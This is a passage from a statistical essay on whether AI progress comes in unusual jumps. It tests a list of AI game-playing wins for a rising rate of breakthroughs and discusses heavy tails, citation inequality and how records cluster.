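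The problem is worse if the analyst also chooses the size of the increase. With a one-year window, a rate 17.5 times the normal one gives a factor of 6.8 from the same single event. With a window of a few days, the factor is close to whatever multiple the analyst chooses. The hypothesis fits this well only because the analyst designed it to match the event.

The problem affects pairs of events too. At the normal rate, a five-year window fixed in advance has a 3% chance of containing two or more events. But if exactly four events fall at random in seventy years, the chance that at least two of them come within five years of each other is

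1 − (1 − 3 × 5/70)^4 ≈ 62%

Someone who searches the whole record for a close pair will therefore usually find one. Hanson set his condition of two in a row before any second event from another team had occurred, so this objection applies less to it. But he did not say how large the advances had to be or how close together.

### Heavy tails and the September 11 comparison

Hanson's main argument was that we can learn little from one very large advance about how advances vary in size. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he used earthquakes and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as comparisons.

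The argument works if the sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Adult height has a thin tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. Deaths in terrorist attacks have a heavy one. A common model for heavy tails is the power law, in which the share of events at least as large as x is

(x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

where x_min is the size at which the pattern starts, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

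*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks with at least ten deaths, α was about 2.4, so doubling the death toll cuts the number of attacks at least that deadly by a factor of about 2.6. An attack in this group would have about one chance in 2,900 of killing at least 3,000 people. Among a thousand such attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly would be 29%. If death tolls had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance would be effectively zero.

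Their actual estimate allowed for uncertainty about the shape of the tail. They removed the September 11 attacks from the data and drew many random samples from the remaining events. They fitted a model of the tail to each sample and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack that large. Using three different models, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of such an attack during those forty years. Data ending in 1998 gave similar results. They concluded that September 11 was not an outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event.

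Even when a very large event fits the historical pattern, the next one can be hard to predict. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) pointed out that Clauset and Woodard's forecast probability of another attack the size of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the model and the assumed frequency of attacks.

For AI, the comparison supports Hanson only if there was already good reason to think that advances have a heavy tail. An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose a field has had 100 advances, each worth at least one year of earlier progress, and that their sizes follow one of three patterns:

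| Pattern of sizes | Share of progress from the largest 1% | Chance of at least one advance of 10+ years | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail (exponential) | 3% | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| Heavy tail (α = 3) | 10% | 63% | 26% |
| Heavier tail (α = 2.5) | 22% | 96% | 83% |

One ten-year advance would be about 50 times as probable with the heavy tail as with the thin one, so anyone who had expected a thin tail should abandon that view. But it would be only 1.5 times as probable with the heavier tail as with the heavy one. Hanson already accepted that innovation includes some large lumps. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI has unusually many, and one advance would be only weak evidence on that question. Two would be about 3 times as probable with the heavier tail as with the heavy one.

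AlphaGo's measured jump was closer to five years than ten, which weakens the evidence further. The chances of at least one five-year advance under the three patterns are 84%, 98% and nearly 100%, so seeing one barely helps distinguish even the thin-tailed pattern from the other two. Clauset and Woodard could also estimate the tail from thousands of smaller attacks, but neither side of the argument about AI has used a comparable record of small and medium-sized advances, all measured on one scale.

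### The citation test

Citations could serve as a proxy for the size of advances. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that bigger advances get more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations. If machine learning had been exceptionally lumpy, even for only the previous five years, the citation data available in 2018 should already show it. He predicted that recent machine-learning citations would not be much more unequal than those of most fields in the past, but gave no figures.

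Testing this requires knowing how unequal citations normally are. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, the distributions from different disciplines and years fell on a single curve. If that held everywhere, a paper with five times its field's average would be equally rare in every field, and a field with citations concentrated in unusually few papers would stand out.

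Their analysis covered 14 fields. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) extended it to 184, using papers from 1999 and ten years of citations. Across all fields, 10% of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of the papers in each field should pass that mark. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. The share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in materials science for paper and wood.

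These differences were mostly not random, since fields that stood out in 1999 tended to stand out in 1994 as well. Uncited papers explained a good part of them. When Waltman and colleagues left those papers out, only 23 of 176 fields deviated that much, and about 14 would be expected to do so by chance. Most fields therefore have roughly similar distributions, but machine learning could differ somewhat from the average without being exceptional.

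Counting papers above 2.36 times the average could also miss the sort of inequality Hanson had in mind. Suppose citations in two fields follow lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.14 in the first field and 1.5 in the second, the top 1% of papers receive 12% of citations in the first and 20% in the second. Yet about 9.3% of papers in each field exceed 2.36 times the average. A better test would compare the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, or to an even smaller group.

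Another difficulty is that the papers of most interest are recent. Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted only three years of citations. But *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) reports that, for papers published in 1984, the adjusted curves for three disciplines matched in the early years and separated later. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a study of machine learning should at least count citations over the same number of years in every field it compares.

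None of these three studies tests Hanson's prediction. They mainly used papers from 1999 or earlier, long before the recent growth of machine learning.

Hanson himself raised the objection that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 3, 2 and 1 years of progress, and in another 300, 20 and 1. If citations depend only on rank, both fields will have the same citation record, and the test will miss a large difference in lumpiness. Hanson thought such a match would be a surprising coincidence, and he wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before accepting the objection.

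Similar citation curves may not require much of a coincidence, though. Hanson's own source, a 2018 paper in *Science*, describes a model in which papers with more citations are more likely to gain new ones. This can make citations very unequal even among papers of similar merit. If the process works in much the same way in every field, fields will have similar curves for reasons that have little to do with the size of their advances.

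Waltman and colleagues found differences between fields, which count against the strictest version of the objection because a pure ranking rule would give every field the same curve. They suggested that some fields may really have a few highly influential papers and many minor ones. But the fields with the most unequal citations also tended to have few citations overall. In petroleum engineering, about two-thirds of papers had no citations after ten years, which could reflect citation habits as easily as progress concentrated in a few large advances.

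Hanson also suggested looking at patents. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, note that patent citations follow a power law, with a few patents receiving far more citations than the rest. They also measured how much of a patent's knowledge persists in later patents. Among the leading patents in magnetic data storage, this measure correlated slightly negatively with citations (−0.2). Citation counts can therefore be a poor guide to lasting influence among the top patents, where lumpiness matters most. Their data do not cover AI.

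### How much progress comes from a few advances

Lumpiness can also be measured directly, as the share of total progress that came from the largest jumps. In AI Impacts' 38 technology trends, although only 1.4% of new data points on average were clear jumps of more than a century of progress at the previous rate, they accounted for an average of 14% of total progress, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. Most progress still came from smaller steps. The large jumps' share is probably lower in a typical technology, given how AI Impacts chose its trends.

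Park and Magee were even more sceptical. They wrote that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance. They argued that ordinary progress can look like a sudden leap when a technology improves quickly and measurements are missing. AI Impacts' robustness check addresses such cases, but it relies on subjective judgement.

Algorithms have improved steadily in some areas and unevenly in others. Grace cites one production-planning problem that software solved about twice as fast each year from 1988 to 2003. For one type of linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, she cites a 3,300-fold speed-up before 2004 and little improvement over the next seven years. Both cases come from people who work on such software, and Grace suspects that the first was chosen because its gains were large.

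A few changes to a single program can account for a large share of its gain. The AlphaGo Zero team tested its new network design against the old one, keeping the search method and training data the same. Switching to residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network to both choose moves and judge positions, instead of a separate network for each, added about 600 more. Together, the two changes added about as much as the gap between Crazy Stone and the first AlphaGo.

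Residual networks had first proved effective in image recognition. One innovation can therefore cause jumps in several areas of AI within a few years, and a list of dates might record each jump as a separate breakthrough.

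## Testing a list of dates for a change in the rate

One large advance is weak evidence about the rate, so a proper test needs a list of dates. Games provide a convenient list, because it is fairly clear when a program first beat a leading human player or team at each game.

| Year | Game | Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Backgammon | BKG 9.8 beat world champion Luigi Villa |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley |
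| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| 1997 | Othello | Logistello beat world champion Takeshi Murakami |
| 2006 | Scrabble | Quackle beat former world champion David Boys |
| 2011 | Jeopardy! | Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | Poker (two players, no betting limit) | Libratus beat four leading professionals |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz |
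| 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beat the world champion team, OG |
| 2022 | Gran Turismo | GT Sophy beat leading drivers |

Some of these entries are debatable. Tinsley withdrew through illness after six draws, so Chinook won the title without winning a game. Hans Berliner, who wrote BKG 9.8, admitted it had been lucky with the dice. AlphaStar played its match in December 2018 and GT Sophy won its race in October 2021, but the table uses the years the results became public. The seventy-year period runs from the summer of 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop met, to the summer of 2026.

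### Comparing two periods

The simplest test splits the record in two and counts the events on each side. If the rate is constant, each event falls in the later period with probability q = t₁/(t₀ + t₁), where t₀ and t₁ are the lengths of the earlier and later periods. As *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out, this holds whatever the rate is, so the analyst does not need to know it. The probability that at least k of n events fall in the later period is

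p = Σ (from i = k to n) [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

An analyst who would have been equally interested in a fall in the rate doubles this figure. With two halves of equal length, q is ½, as for a fair coin toss. One of the eleven wins came before the summer of 1991 and ten after, so p = 2 × (11 + 1)/2¹¹, or about 0.01.

Because counts are whole numbers, the binomial test can rarely reject at exactly 5%. Its actual false-alarm rate is lower, which makes real differences harder to detect. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) gives the example of a buyer who finds no weed seeds in one sample of clover seed and three in another of the same size. The binomial test gives p = 0.25. The paper's alternative estimates a common rate from the data, adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ at least as much, and gives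 p = 0.09. A simpler correction counts only half the probability of the observed result. In simulations in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Gu, Ng and colleagues), this brought the false-alarm rate close to 5%.

When the periods differ in length, the p-value of a two-sided test can depend on how "two-sided" is defined. *exactci* (Fay, 2026), a guide to software for such tests, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of observation with 10 in 20,000. The standard function in the statistical language R adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one, which gives p = 0.042. Doubling the smaller tail gives 0.061. The analyst should therefore choose the definition before looking at the data.

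A more serious weakness is that the result depends on where the analyst puts the boundary between the two periods. If the analyst compares the last ten years with the sixty before them, four of the eleven wins are in the later period, and the two-sided p-value is 0.12. Moving the boundary back one year adds AlphaGo to the later period, and the p-value drops to 0.04.

### The Laplace trend test

The Laplace test needs no boundary, because it uses the date of every event. If the rate is constant and n events occur in T years, their dates are spread evenly over the period, apart from chance. Their average should then be close to the midpoint, T/2. A single date spread evenly over T years has a standard deviation of T/√12, so the average of n dates has one of T/√(12n). The test statistic is the distance from the midpoint in these units:

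U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

If the rate is constant, U approximately follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. A positive U means the events come late in the record, as they would if the rate were rising.

The eleven wins came on average 51 years after 1956, 16 years past the midpoint. The standard deviation of the average is 70/√132, or 6.1 years, so U is about 2.6 and p is about 0.009. Using the years in which AlphaStar and GT Sophy actually won barely changes the result.

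*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the Laplace test as the best one for detecting a rate that changes exponentially, by the same percentage each year. The test works poorly if the rate falls and then rises again, as in the "bathtub" pattern that *Trend testing for NHPP* (Lindqvist, 2014) gives as an example. The early and late events balance, so U can stay near zero even though the rate has changed a great deal. A list of AI advances with many entries in the 1950s and 2010s but few in the 1970s could have this shape.

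*A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 2019) describes alternatives that can detect such patterns. One takes the largest gap between the share of events so far and the share of time elapsed, and multiplies it by √n. A result above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. The largest gap here came just before the checkers win, when 54% of the time had passed but only 9% of the wins had occurred. That gap of 45 percentage points gives 1.50, which is also significant. Both tests assume that events are independent, and clustering can cause false alarms unless the analyst corrects for it.

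### Searching for a change point

A change point is a date at which a rate shifts to a new value. To find one, an analyst can try every date and keep the one that best fits the data. Statisticians have long tested methods for finding change points on a series from British coal mining. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes the series as the dates of explosions that killed ten or more men between March 1851 and March 1962. There were 191 such explosions, about 3.1 a year up to 1891 and 0.9 a year afterwards.

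The fall has several possible explanations. One is the Coal Mines Regulations Act, which Parliament passed in 1887. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) reports an earlier suggestion that the rate dropped abruptly around 1887–1895, perhaps because labour productivity was falling or because the Miners' Federation formed in 1889. It adds that a more precise analysis would adjust for the size of the industry. Most studies find another change around 1945, according to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021), and a search for a single change would miss it.

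Akman and Raftery (1986), in *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, used the coal series as an example when they developed methods for a single change in a Poisson process. In their test, the analyst takes each candidate date t and compares k, the number of events up to then, with the number that a constant rate would produce:

Z(t) = |k − nt/T| / √(n × (t/T) × (1 − t/T))

The largest Z marks the most likely date of a change. By the end of 1891 there had been about 127 explosions, whereas a constant rate would have produced about 70, which gives a Z of about 8.6.

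For a single date chosen in advance, Z would exceed 1.96 about 5% of the time by chance. The largest Z from a search exceeds 1.96 far more often, because each date tried is another chance to find an unusual split. Multiplying p by the number of dates tried, known as the Bonferroni correction, prevents these false alarms but is too strict. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) explain in *Detecting A Single Change-point* that neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so their results are far from independent. They recommend simulation as the simplest solution. The analyst generates thousands of lists with a constant rate, runs the same search on each, and counts how often the largest Z is at least as high as the largest Z from the real list.

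For long lists there is also a formula, which Gyarmati-Szabó, Bogachev and Chen (2010), in *Multiple change-point Poisson model for threshold exceedances of air pollution concentrations*, used to study air pollution in Leeds. If z is the largest value of Z, and the search covers everything except the first and last 1% of the period, then

p ≈ √(2/π) × e^(−z²/2) × (4.6z − 4.6/z + 1/z)

This raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to about 3.3. The coal series passes it easily, with a p below one in a trillion.

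For the eleven game wins, the largest Z is 3.01, at a date just before the checkers win in 1994. If the analyst had chosen that date in advance, p would be 0.003. With the correction for searching over dates, p is about 0.11, so the change is not significant even in the full list. A Bonferroni correction that counts each year as a separate date would give 0.18. The formula is only a rough guide with so few events, so a published result should be based on simulation.

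The date of the change is also uncertain. Z is almost as high, at 2.95, just before AlphaGo's win over Lee in 2016, so the data fit a rise in the mid-2010s about as well as one in the early 1990s. These two rises would have very different explanations.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz found that false alarms tend to fall near the beginning or end of a record. The test is therefore more accurate if the analyst sets, beforehand, a minimum length of time on each side of the change. If the games search had to leave at least seven years on each side, 4.6 in the formula would become 2.2 and p would be about 0.05. But the test then couldn't find a change in the most recent years, where many people suspect one. Even without a minimum, real changes near the end are harder to detect because few events have happened since.

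Searching for the date of a change also tends to exaggerate its size. With a split just before the 1994 win, there was one win in 38 years and then ten in 32, a twelvefold rise in the rate. But the analyst chose that date because the contrast there was large. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a shift in the average of 100 noisy measurements, small enough that the test found it only about half the time. When it did, the estimated shift was 62% too large on average. With 400 measurements, the test nearly always found the shift, and the estimate was only 7% too large on average.

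### One rate or two

A Bayesian analyst compares a model with one constant rate against a model with one rate before some date and another after it. Before seeing the data, the analyst has to say which rates are plausible. A simple choice is an exponential distribution with an average of one event every b years, applied separately to each rate. If k of the n events come before date t, the Bayes factor in favour of two rates is

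B(t) = b × [k! (n − k)! / n!] × (T + b)^(n + 1) / [(t + b)^(k + 1) × (T − t + b)^(n − k + 1)]

If b is five years, the Bayes factor for a change in 1991 is 21, and it reaches 44 for a change just before the checkers win. Averaging over all dates in the seventy years, as with a single event, lowers the factor to 5.4. Someone who began with a 10% probability that the rate had changed should raise it to 38%. On the scale that Gyarmati-Szabó and colleagues use, a factor of 5.4 is "positive" evidence, one step below "strong", which starts at about 12.

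Averaging over the possible dates of a change accounts for the search among them, so no separate correction is needed. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also support the view that nothing changed. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017) tested a related method on simulated series of 100 observations. The method gave a 92% probability of no change for a series that had none, and a 94% probability of a change for a series whose distribution switched halfway through.

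The main weakness is that the answer depends on which rates the analyst assumes are plausible at the outset. If the analyst had expected an average of two wins a year instead of one every five years, the factor for a change in 1991 would be 4.8 instead of 21. Most of the rates assumed plausible would then be far too high for this list, and the model with two rates is penalized for this twice, once for each rate. An analyst should report results for several reasonable starting assumptions.

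### How merging changes the result

All four tests treat the eleven wins as independent, which they probably were not. Deep Blue and Logistello both relied on searching very large numbers of positions, which faster computers had made practical. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five all learned with deep neural networks. A strict merging rule would count the two 1997 wins as one event and the four wins from 2016 to 2019 as another, dated to 2016, reducing the eleven wins to seven events.

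| Test | Eleven separate wins | Seven merged events |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal halves | 1 and 10, p = 0.01 | 1 and 6, p = 0.13 |
| Laplace | U = 2.6, p = 0.009 | U = 1.65, p = 0.10 |
| Change-point search, corrected | p ≈ 0.11 | p ≈ 0.7 |
| Bayes factor, averaged over dates | 5.4 | 1.3 |

After merging, none of the tests gives good evidence of a change. The binomial test is conservative, but that explains only part of this result. Gu and colleagues' correction and Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's method both lower the p-value from 0.13 to 0.07, which is still above the 0.05 threshold.

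The merged result also depends on debatable choices about which events to count. Libratus, the poker program, did not use neural networks, so there is a good case for counting it separately from AlphaGo. Doing so raises U back to 2.0, just past the threshold. The list also leaves out drone racing, where a program named Swift beat champion pilots in a result published in 2023. Adding it to the seven merged events gives a U of 2.1. But an analyst might not regard drone racing as a game, or might merge it with Gran Turismo, since both programs learned to race by trial and error.

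The definition of a win also matters. Suppose a program only had to take a single game from a reigning world champion for a classic board game to count as a win. Othello would move to 1980, when a program called The Moor won one game in a match that it lost. Checkers would move to 1992 and chess to 1996. With all eleven wins kept separate, the first half would then have two wins and the second half nine, and p would rise from 0.01 to 0.07. U would be 2.3, which is still significant. There are so few early wins that changing the date of one can change whether the binomial test gives a significant result.

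### The supply of games and who chose them

Four of the eleven games did not exist in 1956. Jeopardy! first aired in 1964, and the first Gran Turismo came out in 1997, StarCraft II in 2010 and Dota 2 in 2013. Othello is not among the four because it is a modern form of Reversi, which dates from the nineteenth century. No program could have won at Dota 2 in the first half of the record, however fast AI was progressing. Without these four games, U falls to 1.3 and p rises to 0.20, even if every remaining win counts separately.

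The older games also run out, like the problems on a fixed list. By 2017, AI had won all seven that existed in 1956, so the lack of wins since then is not evidence of a slowdown.

Counting wins per year that each game stayed unbeaten allows for the shrinking supply of unbeaten games. The seven games produced one win in a combined 233 unbeaten years before the summer of 1991, and six wins in 81 unbeaten years after it. Using these totals as the lengths of the two periods in the binomial test gives a p of about 0.003. This value is approximate because the totals depend on when the wins happened, but it shows that the shrinking supply can hide a rise in the rate.

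That figure has its own bias, since the seven games are on the list because programs won at them. A list written in 1956 would probably have included some games at which people still win. If it had included five such games, p would be about 0.03.

A rise in wins per unbeaten game would still not show that breakthroughs had become more frequent. If programs improve steadily at every game while the best humans stay about as good as they were, there will be no wins for decades, then several close together as programs pass the human level in one game after another. The steady rise in chess programs' ratings before Deep Blue's win fits this explanation.

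The people who build the programs also choose the games. Companies built six of the eleven winners: Deep Blue and Watson (IBM), AlphaGo and AlphaStar (DeepMind), OpenAI Five (OpenAI), and GT Sophy (Sony). A company has good reason to pick a famous game that it expects to win and to publicize the result. If more companies entered the field, the list would therefore gain more entries even if the technology improved no faster.

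Archaeologists have a similar problem when they estimate past populations from the number of dated remains in each period. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, warn that the remains must be representative. Researchers who want to know when a culture began or ended may date its oldest and youngest samples, which can make the population appear to have grown at exactly those times. A large, well-funded project can also produce enough dates to outweigh the rest. Heaton and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can fix such biases, and that users have to know how the samples were collected.

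Looking only at the most successful cases can mislead in the same way. In *When games meet reality*, Forró, Cauwels and Sornette (2012) checked whether Zynga, a maker of Facebook games, launched new games at a constant rate. Launches of its top 20 games appeared to speed up toward the end. The increase disappeared when they counted all of Zynga's games, and they attributed the apparent increase to having too few data points. For AI, the equivalent check would be to list every serious match between a program and a leading player, including matches that the program lost or that received little publicity.

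### How many events a test needs

The power of the two-period test depends mainly on the number of events and the size of the change. If the rate becomes r times as high halfway through, the later half should contain a share s = r/(1 + r) of all events. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the number of events required is approximately

n = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))]² / (s − ½)²

where 1.96 sets the 5% threshold and 0.84 the 80% power. For a tripling, s is 0.75 and the formula gives (0.98 + 0.36)²/0.0625, or about 29 events. The table also shows the exact power of the test with as many events as the two versions of the games list.

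| True rise in the rate | Events needed for 80% power | Power with 11 events | Power with 7 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 68 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 times | 29 | 20% | 13% |
| 5 times | 15 | 43% | 28% |
| 10 times | 9 | 74% | 51% |

With eleven events, the test would miss a real tripling of the rate four times out of five. It is also less likely to detect a tenfold rise than it would be with nine events, because the cutoff must be a whole number of events. With either nine or eleven, the test rejects a constant rate only if at most one event falls in the sparser half. If the rate is constant, this happens 3.9% of the time with nine events but 1.2% of the time with eleven, so the test is stricter with eleven.

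The formula is somewhat optimistic because it uses a bell-curve approximation. Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, notes that such approximations require fewer events than the exact method but may not reach the intended power. With 29 events, the exact binomial test detects a tripling 71% of the time, not 80%. A one-sided test needs fewer events because it looks only for a rise. For that test, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's exact figures work out at about 28 events for the binomial method and 24 for their own.

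These requirements are high for AI breakthroughs. Suppose there was one breakthrough every five years from 1956 to 1991, and the rate then tripled. The seventy years would contain about 28 breakthroughs, roughly enough to detect the change. If the rate had only doubled, there would be about 21, but the test would need 68. To reach 68 at these rates, the periods before and after the change would each have to last 113 years.

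A recent change is even harder to detect. If the rate tripled only ten years ago, the full record would contain about 18 breakthroughs on average. A test comparing the last ten years with the previous sixty would need about 32 breakthroughs to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

An analyst could get a longer list by lowering the threshold for a breakthrough. A list of 68 events instead of 7 would make a doubling of the rate detectable, if the smaller advances became more frequent by the same factor as the large ones. But lists tend to miss more of the smaller early advances, so the longer list may also be more biased.

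### Why a non-significant result does not show a constant rate

A p-value above 5% means that a constant rate could reasonably have produced the data, but a changing rate might have too. For the seven merged events, with one in the first half and six in the second, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from 0.7 to about 280 times. That range includes a constant rate, a doubling and a tenfold rise. For the eleven separate wins, the interval runs from 1.4 to about 430 times, which excludes a constant rate but leaves the size of the rise almost unknown.

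NIST makes the same point about machine repairs. In one example, a machine needs five repairs, and the gaps between them mostly get longer, as they would if the machine were becoming more reliable. The later gap is longer in seven of the ten possible pairs of gaps, but 95% confidence would require nine. NIST concludes that the improvement may well be real but that five repairs are too few to prove it.

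To argue that the rate has stayed about the same, an analyst should first state the smallest rise that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. If the rate really is constant and the two periods are equally long, the analyst needs about 65 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, which is nearly as many as are needed to detect one.

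## Clusters that appear without any change in the rate

The usual tests for a change in the rate assume that breakthroughs are independent. But one advance can lead to others, as AlphaGo led to AlphaGo Zero. A new tool can also produce advances in several fields at about the same time. Google researchers published the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017. By the end of 2020, researchers had used versions of it for the language model GPT-3, for image recognition, and for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Funding also comes in waves, so many projects start and finish in the same few years.

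Counts from a constant-rate Poisson process have a variance equal to their mean. Clustering makes the variance larger, which statisticians call overdispersion. Suppose breakthroughs always come in quick groups of three, and a group arrives every 15 years on average. The long-run rate is one breakthrough every five years. The number of groups in a decade has a mean and a variance of 2/3. Counting breakthroughs instead of groups multiplies the mean by 3 and the variance by 9, which gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 6.

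| Breakthroughs in a decade | Independent (Poisson) | Groups of three | Groups of varying size (negative binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 34.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 14.4% | 13.2% |

The last column uses the negative binomial distribution, the standard model for overdispersed counts, with the same mean and variance as the groups of three. All three columns have the same long-run rate. But if breakthroughs cluster, an analyst who announces a rise after any decade with five or more will be wrong in 13% or 14% of decades, compared with 5% if they don't cluster.

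### How records bunch in nine fields

Yin and Wang's *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) is the largest study of this kind of bunching. They collected 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks, each with a clear measure of performance, and put the solutions to each task in order. A solution sets a record if it beats every earlier solution to the same task.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
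|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
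| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Yin and Wang found the same three regularities in every field. First, the waits between records have a heavy tail. Many records come in short bursts, and most attempts fall in a few long stretches without a record. The probability of a wait of w attempts falls roughly as w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. They acknowledge that power laws are hard to establish from data, so they also ran a second check. If the waits follow a power law, the number of attempts since the last record should stay at a roughly constant share of all attempts so far, and it did.

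Second, the number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than the logarithm of that number. Third, past records help to predict the next one. The longer it has been since the last record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. The variance in the number of records therefore grows roughly with the square of the mean, whereas it could not exceed the mean if records were independent.

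### Why n attempts bring about n/ln n records

Two simple models give upper and lower limits on the expected number of records. If every attempt has the same chance of setting a record, the expected number is proportional to n, the number of attempts. If every attempt is a fresh random draw, the nth is the best so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n (ln n).

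Yin and Wang combine the two ideas. They treat a solution as many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. A radical attempt draws new random scores for all the components. An incremental attempt starts from the best existing solution and redraws one component's score. If the new score is higher, it sets a record and the search moves to the next component. If not, the next incremental attempt retries the same component.

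The first attempt to improve a component has a one-in-two chance of success, because it compares one random score with another. After k failures, the existing score is the best of k + 1 draws. The chance of getting that far without a success is 1/(k + 1), and the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). By the tenth attempt, the chance has dropped to one in eleven. A success moves the search to a fresh component, where the chance is one in two again, so records tend to follow each other closely. An unlucky run of attempts leads to a long gap before the next record.

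The average wait comes from adding up the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n

The sum stops at n because no wait within the record can be longer than the record itself. With an average wait of about ln n, n attempts bring about n/ln n records. If a share p of attempts is incremental, the full expression is

p × n/ln n + (1 − p) × ln n

The first term soon dominates, so the curve has much the same shape for any p above zero, though its height depends on p.

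| Attempts | Records if every attempt is a fresh draw (ln n) | Yin and Wang's model (n/ln n) | Records at a constant one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 145 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1,086 | 2,000 |

This model produces clusters of breakthroughs and long gaps between them, even though the rules of the search never change. Someone looking at a short period could easily mistake these for a change in the pace of research.

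The model also predicts that records come faster when everyone can see the best solution. One series of programming contests originally published all entries immediately, but later hid them for the first two days. Yin and Wang found about 2.3 times as many records in open phases as in closed ones of the same length. In closed contests, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. When AI laboratories keep their methods private, a single team may therefore produce a run of advances, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo and its successors.

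### Attempts, years and landmarks

These results are harder to apply to a list of breakthroughs by year because Yin and Wang measured time in attempts. A drought of 200 attempts might last a decade in a small field and a week in a large one, and the number of people working on AI has grown enormously. There is also less evidence about AI than the totals suggest, since Kaggle alone supplied 85% of all attempts. The AI tasks average only 27 algorithms each, too few for a single benchmark to show whether records follow n/ln n or a straight line. The conclusion for AI therefore depends on pooling 385 short histories and on their resemblance to the longer ones.

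A benchmark record is also a much smaller advance than a landmark such as AlphaGo, since an improvement of even a tenth of a percentage point counts. Suppose the variance in the number of records is 20 times the mean, but only one record in a hundred, at random, is a breakthrough. The variance in the number of breakthroughs is then only 1 + 0.01 × (20 − 1), or about 1.2, times their mean. In Yin and Wang's model, the clusters consist of incremental refinements, while the radical attempts that set records are independent of each other and become rarer over time. If only radical steps count as breakthroughs, the model gives no reason to expect them to cluster.

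*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used calendar years instead. It tracked the near-best products in 1.74 million records of electronic components on 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips. It counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Runs of consecutive years with such advances lasted only one year in 77.8% of cases. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average.

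Short runs of years with advances don't rule out clustering, because the expected length of a run depends on how common advances were. If advances came independently in 22% of years, 78% of runs would last a single year. If they were much rarer than that, a 78% share would mean that they clustered. Yearly data also can't show several advances within one year.

### The dispute over basic innovations

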